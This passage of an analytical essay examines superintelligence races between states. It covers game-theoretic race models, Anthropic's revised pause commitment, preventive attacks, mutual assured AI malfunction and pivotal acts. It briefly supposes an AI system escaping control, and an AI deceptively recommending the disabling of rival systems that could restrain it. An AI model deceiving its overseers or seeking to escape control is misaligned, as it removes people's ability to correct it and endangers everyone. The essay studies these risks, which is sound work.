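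Two countries that make the same choice each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

but costs *c*. The table shows one country's payoffs when *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent, all made-up figures that make *g* equal to 2.

| Cost of acceleration and country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
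|---|---|---|
| Cost 1, hold back | 6 | 3 |
| Cost 1, accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| Cost 3, hold back | 6 | 1 |
| Cost 3, accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. So both accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever *g* is greater than *c*.

With a cost of 3, a country does best to match its rival, whether the rival holds back or accelerates. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, and so is a race. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than g/c, which is two thirds here. If the cost were 10, the threshold would be only 20 per cent.

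The prospect of a singleton makes restraint harder because it lowers *B*. Abraham and colleagues assume that the losing country still benefits from using the winner's technology. If losing instead meant permanent subjection and *B* fell to −10, *g* would rise from 2 to 5. A cost of 3 would then no longer prevent a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated decisions can help. In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Suppose that both agree to hold back and that either will accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If we ignore the profits from AI before AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

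c > (1 − p)·g.

If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per round, cheating brings an expected gain of only 0.2, because the head start lasts one round before the rival accelerates too. A loss of 1 is enough to deter cheating. If the chance rose to 60 per cent, the gain would be 1.2 and the agreement would break down. Restraint may therefore be easiest to arrange while AGI still seems distant, though governments may then feel the least need for it.

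Both countries have another reason to keep to the agreement if a careful pace produces better commercial AI in the meantime, and another reason to break it if cheating brings large profits straight away. The agreement also depends on each country noticing quickly when the other cheats.

The model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If one believes that accelerated development is safe, it may race even when the danger is high, and its rival may race in response. The model also treats acceleration as equally dangerous whether one country accelerates or both do, although two hurried projects might be more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list both assumptions among the model's limitations.

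### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are better reasons to avoid a race. American advocates of racing generally assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would endanger even the winner. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished. The winner might lose control of its system. If the winner kept control, the few people in charge could use the system against their own country's democracy.

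Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage makes a loss of control both more harmful and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely it is. It would be more harmful because a system able to defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. The risk also rises because the system would have to outperform all other advanced AI at the time, even if rivals combined theirs. They think this probably requires a sudden jump in ability, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself. Methods for controlling earlier systems might then stop working, and researchers would have little time to replace them.

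A race makes misalignment more likely by drawing money and people away from work on control. Secrecy could add to the risk. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) warns that a military programme would prevent the open research and broad collaboration needed to solve the control problem.

The argument is weaker if a country gains its advantage gradually, as in the economic takeover discussed in the previous section. Its researchers could then study each generation of AI before building the next. Katzke and Futerman consider this route less likely because rivals would foresee the result and could steal the technology or interfere. If that judgment is wrong, a country could gain a decisive advantage without a high risk of losing control.

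A rational government could gamble with human survival. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the US government considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence. But if it could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, it would hold back for the same reason.

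For this reason, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A trust dilemma is a coordination game in which both countries would rather hold back together than race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and its cautious rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that the other will too. Verification could therefore work even if it were far from perfect.

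Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering only superintelligence to work reasonably well, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that foreign intelligence services could spot. They concede that such projects would be harder to spot if developers could spread the training across many smaller sites or needed much less computing power. They think a treaty on all AI would fail, because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart and inspectors might learn too many military secrets.

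Their payoffs depend on the assumption that governments mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate the world might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. A government that wanted to found a protective singleton for good reasons might have the same preference, because restraint would leave humanity exposed to engineered pandemics and other state risks. Such a government would face a trust dilemma only if it thought the danger of racing outweighed the benefits it expected from a singleton. Whether it should think so depends largely on the chance of misalignment, which is disputed.

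### Spending a lead on safety

The main safety argument for racing builds on Bostrom's point that a front-runner can use its lead to take extra precautions. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument, because in it a leader that is far enough ahead makes its system completely safe. A careful country might therefore try to increase its lead early so that it can slow down later without being overtaken.

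A longer lead can greatly reduce the chance of misalignment if safety work progresses quickly. If that chance starts at 20 per cent and safety work halves it every year, a project that spends a four-month lead on safety reduces it to about 16 per cent, while one that spends two years reduces it to 5 per cent. If safety work reduces the chance by only a tenth each year, even a two-year lead leaves it at about 16 per cent.

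The front-runner must also use its lead to make the system safer. A leader that doesn't know how far behind its rivals are may hurry unnecessarily, and a government that has promised its voters or generals a quick victory may use its lead to build a more capable system instead. Commercial investors could apply similar pressure. Extra years of testing also help less if, as Yudkowsky argues, the decisive problems appear only after the system has become powerful.

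Katzke and Futerman also argue that a nuclear-armed rival might attack if it is hopelessly behind, so a project may be safe from attack only while its rival still expects a good chance of winning. But a race that close leaves the front-runner no spare time for safety. Their argument is strongest when the lead is visible and the competitors are hostile great powers. It is much weaker when they are allies or companies, which can't bomb one another's data centres.

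### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, appeared to have promised to put safety ahead of speed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards needed at each, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original wording, which appears in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

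Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy on 24 February, describing it as a voluntary framework and promising more transparency and accountability. This version no longer committed the company to pause training or delay releases, even if development outpaced its existing safety measures. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed this and told Business Insider that its reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

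*Racing to the Precipice* predicts a more extreme version of this behaviour. In its model, a front-runner with no lead over its rivals takes no precautions at all, while Anthropic has kept a safety policy and given up only a demanding part of it. The decision can also be reasonably defended, because a developer that pauses without a lead may let a less careful competitor finish first, which could increase the total risk.

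In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the day of the announcement, a member of Anthropic who had pushed for the change writes that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

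That question matters for any agreement between rivals. In the RAND example with a cost of 3, each side needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will hold back. A promise that a developer can drop when competition intensifies gives its rivals some confidence when competition is weak, but very little when the race is close and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

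## Preventive attack by rivals who expect to be dominated

A government that is losing the race and can't rely on its rival's promises may decide to use force while it still can. This would be a preventive attack, which differs from a pre-emptive one, launched because a country thinks the enemy is about to strike. The attacker could hack a training run, sabotage a power supply or fire missiles at data centres, and any of these could start a war between nuclear powers.

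### Why a rising power can't promise to be generous

War between rational governments is hard to explain, because it destroys things that the two sides could have kept. If one country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it could take roughly 60 per cent of what is in dispute and leave the rest to its rival, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why governments fail to reach such bargains. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, and so misjudge what the other side will accept. Even if they agree about their strength, they may face a commitment problem, in which one of them would have an incentive to break the bargain later.

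A commitment problem can arise when one country is growing stronger. It doesn't want its rival to attack now, so it promises to be generous in future. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and the rival will have to give way. The rival foresees this and disregards the promise.

In Fearon's model, the rising country makes a demand in every period, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. The rising country's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂ from then on. Before the shift, the most it can offer is everything in dispute for one period. After the shift, it demands so much that the rival is only just willing to accept. The rival does better by attacking at the start if

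δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the weight governments give to each period compared with the one before. The rival's cost of war, *c*, is a multiple of what the disputed goods are worth in one period. The left side grows with the expected shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost that peace would save.

Suppose the rival's chance of prevailing is 40 per cent now and 5 per cent after the shift, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Suppose also that everything in dispute is worth 100 points over all future time. Ten of those points fall in the present period, so the rising country can hand over at most 10 before it becomes stronger.

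| Rival's cost of war | Value of attacking now | Best peace on offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 37 | about 12 | Attack |
| 20 points | 20 | 10 | Attack |
| 35 points | 5 | 10 | Peace |

The rival gains by attacking as long as the losses from war are below 30 points. The inequality as written covers only the first row. With higher losses, the rising country can take everything after the shift without provoking a war, so the rival's later share is zero. In the first row, a promise to leave the rival 38 points forever would be better for both countries than war, if anyone could enforce it.

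The rival in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. It judges the other side's intentions correctly, so better diplomacy or intelligence wouldn't remove the motive.

The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. If the rising country's chance of winning climbed from 60 to 95 per cent in seven equal steps, one in each period, the inequality would fail at every step, even if war did no damage. The rising country could compensate its rival for each small loss of power by conceding more in the present. A slow takeoff therefore weakens the motive to attack even if it leads to the same final balance of power.

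The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed what is at stake in most disputes. Suppose the rival would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war. It would never start one deliberately, but sabotage with a 40 per cent chance of success would still be worthwhile if the chance of nuclear escalation were below 3 per cent. A government that expected to lose only 200 points in a nuclear war would accept a chance of up to 15 per cent.

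Fearon's main historical example is the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk a war that other causes helped bring about.

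### Whether founders can make a promise to everyone credible

A country that falls behind can usually hope to recover, because its rival may stagnate or lose allies. It could have no such hope under a protective singleton. The founders would presumably promise to protect everybody, including the people of rival countries, but those countries would want to know what could hold the founders to that promise.

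In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states, which they call "trampling". One difficulty is that a country's restraint today is weak evidence of how it would behave once other countries could no longer constrain it, and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside the gains from domination. Another is that intentions can change. A new president may not share the old one's scruples, and the prospect of absolute power may corrupt a government that made its promise sincerely.

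Governments normally make promises more credible by staking their reputation on them. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seems to gain from it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings with the offender, but they can do so only if they still have some power.

A promise would be more reliable if the party making it gave up the ability to break it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It suits a country that only wants a large lead better than it suits the founders of a singleton, because the power a protective singleton needs to police dangerous technology would probably also let it overthrow a government. Without that power, it might no longer be able to protect anyone.

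Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals to make compensating gains. The founders of a singleton could do the equivalent by giving rivals a share in its control before becoming strong enough to act without anyone's consent.

The founders may not have to convince their rivals completely that they won't be dominated. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use it to trample its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival put the probabilities of these at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the ones before. It would then see a 10 per cent chance of being trampled, and a modest assurance might be enough to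 prevent an attack. But founders who describe their plan openly remove much of the doubt that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States is about to gain one.

A promise also can't remove the fear that the founders will lose control of their system. A government that fully trusts its rival's leaders might still want to destroy their data centre, because a misaligned singleton would not keep those leaders' promises.

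### What leaders would have to believe

The most direct study of the question is RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), which applies a framework of risk factors to three scenarios. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well the available forms of attack would work
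- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

According to the study, attack is most likely if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first country's advantage will last. The study still describes war as improbable in absolute terms.

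Advocates of a protective singleton must argue that superintelligence will confer decisive power and that whoever has it first can keep it, since otherwise it couldn't protect the world for long. These claims are also most of what makes an attack by rivals likely, so advocates alarm foreign governments more as they become more persuasive at home. Import AI describes a similar problem for anyone who briefs policymakers on powerful AI, because leaders who understand the technology may also see more reason to attack.

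The study also finds that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. This is plausible because a country with a working system has seen what it can do and may have better weapons. A country that expects its lead to fade also has a reason to use it quickly. The founders of a singleton may therefore be the attackers, especially if they decide that it isn't safe while anyone else can build another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese development.

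*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's article to superintelligence, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state builds one. A RAND newsletter summarises research that found a major war unlikely, partly because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them and because nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. These restraints are real, but they developed in conflicts where backing down didn't mean permanent subjection.

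Much depends on whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. Fearon doubts it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that even a very capable AI system could not guarantee a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence. This is because nobody could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly expects even a superintelligence to struggle against nuclear deterrence. It adds that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

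If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival has less reason to attack, because it could still refuse to submit. But then the founders could not impose a singleton on it without its consent or a way to neutralise its weapons, and a programme to neutralise them would be the most provocative thing they could do.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why those beliefs could be badly wrong. AI capability is hard to measure, unlike missiles, which satellites can count, and a cyberattack may have secretly weakened a country's defences. Each side could then enter a war expecting to win. Some analysts also fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Even if it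 couldn't, a government that suspected it could might be quicker to fire in a crisis.

Fearon's 1995 article also describes when a first-strike advantage rules out a stable peace. Suppose a country has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 30 per cent chance if its enemy does. A stable peace is possible only if the two countries' costs of war add up to at least half the value of what they dispute. Otherwise, one side will be tempted to strike however they divide it. Fearon finds no leaders who reasoned in quite this way, even in July 1914, and thinks first-strike advantages usually make a settlement harder to reach rather than impossible.

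Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before artificial general intelligence arrives, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's proposal would help prevent miscalculation, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem, since the two countries in Fearon's model know each other's strength exactly and fight anyway. A faster race would also turn a series of small shifts in power into one large one.

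There is little sign so far that either leading government is considering a preventive war over AI. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a private American project could still alarm China. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military writers treated the company's achievement as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest.

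### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The prospect of attack by rivals might deter anyone from making a bid for domination. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert interference with training to physical damage to its data centres.

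Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would have a reason to intervene whether or not the leading state kept control of its system, since an uncontrolled system might threaten everyone and a state that kept control might dominate everyone. A sensible government would therefore not provoke its rivals. The three say they are describing incentives that states already have and deny that they are advocating attacks. They also propose to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and to keep the United States competitive.

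Under MAIM, any power able to attack the necessary data centres could veto the founding of a protective singleton. This would protect the world from a reckless founding, but it would also block a careful one, because rivals couldn't easily tell the two apart.

Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a foreign AI project would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and progress in AI offers no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also hope to finish its system before a rival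 attacked, and then use the system to prevent the attack. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough.

A threat can be both not credible and dangerously unstable if the government making it has no effective limited attack. The government would do nothing while the situation remained unclear, but in a panic it might use the only weapons it expected to work.

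The objection about hundreds of targets applies most clearly to missiles and bombs. Sabotaging one decisive training run could be a much smaller operation, particularly if the work were concentrated at a few very large sites. But the sabotage would only delay the project, and the owner would use that time to protect it better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic missiles.

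Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because each could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM instead relies on a constant readiness to strike first.

The disagreement is partly about takeoff speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields, so no country would have a single moment at which it could dominate the rest. Fearon's inequality partly supports him, because a series of small shifts gives a rival much less reason to attack than one large shift. Mazarr's argument would be much weaker if AI research suddenly sped up a hundredfold. He concedes that leaders who expect a sudden change might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

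### Preparing to ride out an attack

Instead of threats, Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He doesn't expect them to trust these promises much, so each country would also watch the other's progress, keep up with it and make its own society harder to disrupt. Each could also disperse and hide its data centres, defend them actively and build spare capacity.

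*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related proposal for the United States. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it absorbs the blow and can still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be similarly resilient, and they want the United States to develop defences against new weapons that an adversary might build with AI. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it. This would reduce both the fear of arriving second and the temptation to arrive first.

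This would reduce the value of a first strike without requiring either side to trust the other. It would work best if both countries adopted it. If the leader alone hardened its data centres, the rival might think it was preparing to found a singleton that nobody could interrupt, and might attack before the work was finished. Even mutual resilience is a plan for a world with several AI powers, because the founders of a singleton would eventually have to overcome the defences that made everyone else feel safe.

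*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests another reason for restraint. In its game-theoretic model, cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to other actors can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The reasoning resembles that behind Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

### Why preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have been rare

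The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It expected to lose this monopoly, and some prominent people favoured using it while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, US Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly said the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned his speech, and President Truman said within days that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

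The United States had practical as well as moral reasons for restraint. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, concluded that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun much of Eurasia. Many officials also expected to have more time to decide whether to attack. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the monopoly ended about four years earlier.

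Most importantly, losing the nuclear monopoly did not put the United States under Soviet rule. It became more vulnerable but remained rich, well armed and able to deter an attack. In Fearon's terms, the expected shift in power was too small to justify a war. A government that expected to live permanently under somebody else's singleton would have a stronger reason to attack.

Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear programme in June 1981 by bombing the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. The conditions were unusually favourable. The programme depended on one large building that Iraq couldn't hide or quickly replace. Israel had a reason to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little in return. Even so, many scholars think the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin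 a larger and more secret weapons programme. Later strikes on nuclear sites in Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 also hit countries without nuclear weapons.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which is a strong reason to expect restraint from anyone considering an attack on their AI projects. An AI system would also be harder to destroy than a plutonium reactor, because its developer can keep copies at several sites. And no event in AI development marks the last safe moment to attack as clearly as the start-up of a reactor does.

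As Mueller points out, a government that attacks a rival's AI project through hacking, sabotage or assassination can hide its part, so the threat of retaliation may not deter it. It might therefore take this route even if it would never send bombers. A limited operation could still lead to war if the victim blamed the wrong country or mistook the sabotage for the start of an invasion.

The historical cases are also more relevant to a leader than to a desperate runner-up. The United States was deciding whether to preserve its nuclear monopoly, and Israel, which most governments believed already had nuclear weapons, was preserving a regional one. These cases are closer to the scenario judged relatively more likely in RAND's study, in which the leading country attacks to keep its lead.

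War may be a strong argument against a founding even if it adds little to the establishment risk, measured as a danger to humanity's long-term survival. Suppose, using invented figures, that a founding has a 20 per cent chance of provoking an attack, that one attack in ten leads to a general nuclear war, and that one such war in ten permanently ruins humanity's prospects. War would then add only 0.2 percentage points to the establishment risk, far less than misalignment does on Carlsmith's estimates. But the founders would be accepting a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear war that could kill hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no say in the attempt.

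## Shutting down other projects by unilateral action

A developer with a lead might try to end the race by using its AI system to shut down every other project before anyone could respond. AI safety researchers call this a pivotal act, meaning one action, made possible by advanced AI, that durably prevents others from building dangerous AI. The idea appeals because a system that has to do only one thing well might be easier to align than one that protects the world from everything, but a few people would be deciding for everyone, probably in a hurry.

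### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky introduced the term with a broader meaning. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, applies it to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry keeps the definition strict because people are tempted to stretch it to cover whatever they already work on. Neither curing cancer nor raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would qualify. Arbital compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck in which a red ace is an aligned superintelligence and a black ace is a misaligned one. Dealing slightly more slowly makes no real difference, because an ace will turn up anyway, but changing the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal.

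One of Arbital's examples is a limited AI system that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. They would get through about 27 years of alignment research in a day without touching anyone else's project, though they might still fail. Most of the controversy is about the more aggressive idea of stopping rival projects by force. The argument for it has four steps:

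1. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. Even if the first project builds a safe system, a later project may build an unsafe one.
3. Weak measures will not stop the later projects.
4. The first project must therefore use its system to stop them.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts the first two steps of the argument but opposes its conclusion. If each of ten later projects had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65 per cent, however safe the first system was. A commenter on Critch's post doubts the second step, because a safe first system could help people defend themselves and could deter attacks by other AI systems. The commenter concedes that attackers often have the advantage and that less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

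Yudkowsky defends the third step in a passage that Critch quotes in a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He argues that people who want to stop all dangerous projects can't do so today because their opponents are about as capable as they are. They would need a system that can do things they can't, and a system that powerful is not safe by default. Using AI to publish better arguments would be harmless, but it wouldn't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient action is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems. He uses it to show how much power is needed and doesn't recommend it.

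Even that would not be enough, since factories could make new chips. The project would have to stop them in every country, for years, against the wishes of governments that might regard it as an enemy. An organisation able to do this would nearly meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if its founders had planned only one action, so a pivotal act is not a clear alternative to founding a singleton.

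### Harm done by the intention

Critch's main objection is that planning a pivotal act does harm years before anyone could carry it out. An organisation that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. Other institutions will then distrust it and stop cooperating. As it grows, its employees will start to distrust one another, and a recruit with conventional opinions may look like a possible traitor. If the organisation ever obtains a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, which will make rash decisions hard to stop. In his second post, Critch adds that chief executives should be nervous about such employees, who might also turn on their own company for the greater good.

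Competitors will hear about the plan, if only from people who change jobs. They may fear that the organisation will destroy the world by mistake or harm them in the attempt, and so may hurry to finish first. *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* presents a game that helps to explain this reaction, though it is an informal forum post whose author did not check the results carefully.

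In the game, two equally capable projects decide whether to accelerate. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each, and the status quo is worth 0. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a project values its own safe AI at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, that building a system carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that one project is already accelerating. The other can expect 0.26 if it stays out. If the winner can't stop the loser, joining exposes the world to a second 10 per cent risk, and the expected payoff falls to about 0.17. But if the first safe system immediately stops all other development, the world runs the risk only once, and joining is worth about 0.31. The prospect of a pivotal act therefore gives the second project a reason to race. Its joining adds no danger in this game, but it would if close competitors took fewer safety precautions, as they do in the racing model of Armstrong,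 Bostrom and Shulman.

Critch also argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a developer doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it builds general AI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and some of those outsiders may then help bring in regulation. There are also many measures short of a forced shutdown. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, for example, a fall in general funding for AI and a shift of researchers and money from riskier to less risky projects.

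Finally, Critch agrees that humanity should have emergency means of disabling hardware, for use against an AI system that has escaped control or a country that is developing one recklessly, but he objects to AI developers planning to build and use such means themselves. One reason is that the AI system that recommends or carries out the intervention might be deceptive. An order to disable every competing system would greatly benefit a misaligned AI, because those systems might be the only ones able to restrain it.

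### Whether anyone else would act

The most direct reply came from a commenter on Critch's first post, who wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour pivotal acts usually imagine a world like the present one, in which they are worried and most institutions are not. The commenter thinks they have considered persuading governments but are much more pessimistic about it than Critch is. The history of dangerous biology gives some support to both sides. There is still no worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though the danger of a plague is easier to explain than the danger of an AI system. But in 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

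A supporter of pivotal acts can accept that the intention to carry one out does harm and still think the plan worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing for a pivotal act halves the chance that governments will act in time, and that the act has a 20 per cent chance of working if they don't. If governments would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of acting in time, preparing raises the total chance of success to about 24 per cent, but if they would have a 60 per cent chance, it lowers the total to 44 per cent. Preparing makes no difference to the total if governments would otherwise have a one in three chance. This calculation favours the pivotal act because it leaves out any harm a failed attempt would do.

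In a debate about Critch's second post, a defender of pivotal acts distinguishes two meanings of "safer". Extra procedures may make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to be followed by one, if they delay it until a careless project has caught up. The defender's example is the American ban on unapproved Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more from a lack of testing. The defender also objects to making the subject taboo, because if a pivotal act turns out to be necessary, people who have debated it for years will probably choose better than people who think of it at the last minute. This is a good reason to discuss pivotal acts openly, but Critch's warnings about hiring and trust apply mainly to organisations that prepare one.

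Another participant thinks that an act planned as a pivotal act has only a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution, and expects more from many smaller changes. A commenter on *Pivotal Acts means something specific* complains that the term encourages people to look for heroic actions, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. These critics would agree with Yudkowsky that no small measure is enough by itself, but they disagree with him about whether many small measures can add up.

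Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions and countries together bring about a change as large as a pivotal act is meant to achieve. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet much more secure and use a network of devices to physically disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. Critch thinks the process would be safer and easier because the world would not change all at once and fewer people would feel threatened. He doesn't claim that humanity will manage the necessary coordination.

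Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would be wrong. These concerns are fair, and a network that addressed them well might need an authority much like a singleton. But how such an authority comes about still matters, because states that help to design the network can insist on limits to its use, which the targets of a sudden shutdown can't do.

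### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who want only the common good may disagree about whether a particular pivotal act would help. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

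Suppose that a proposed act would in fact do harm, that five developers could each carry it out, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With *n* developers and an individual chance of error *p*, it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches certainty as *n* grows. None of the developers has to be selfish or biased for this to happen.

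The physicist Joseph Rotblat is one of the paper's historical examples. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether speaking up was a mistake. A developer who fears a careless rival would reason much as he did.

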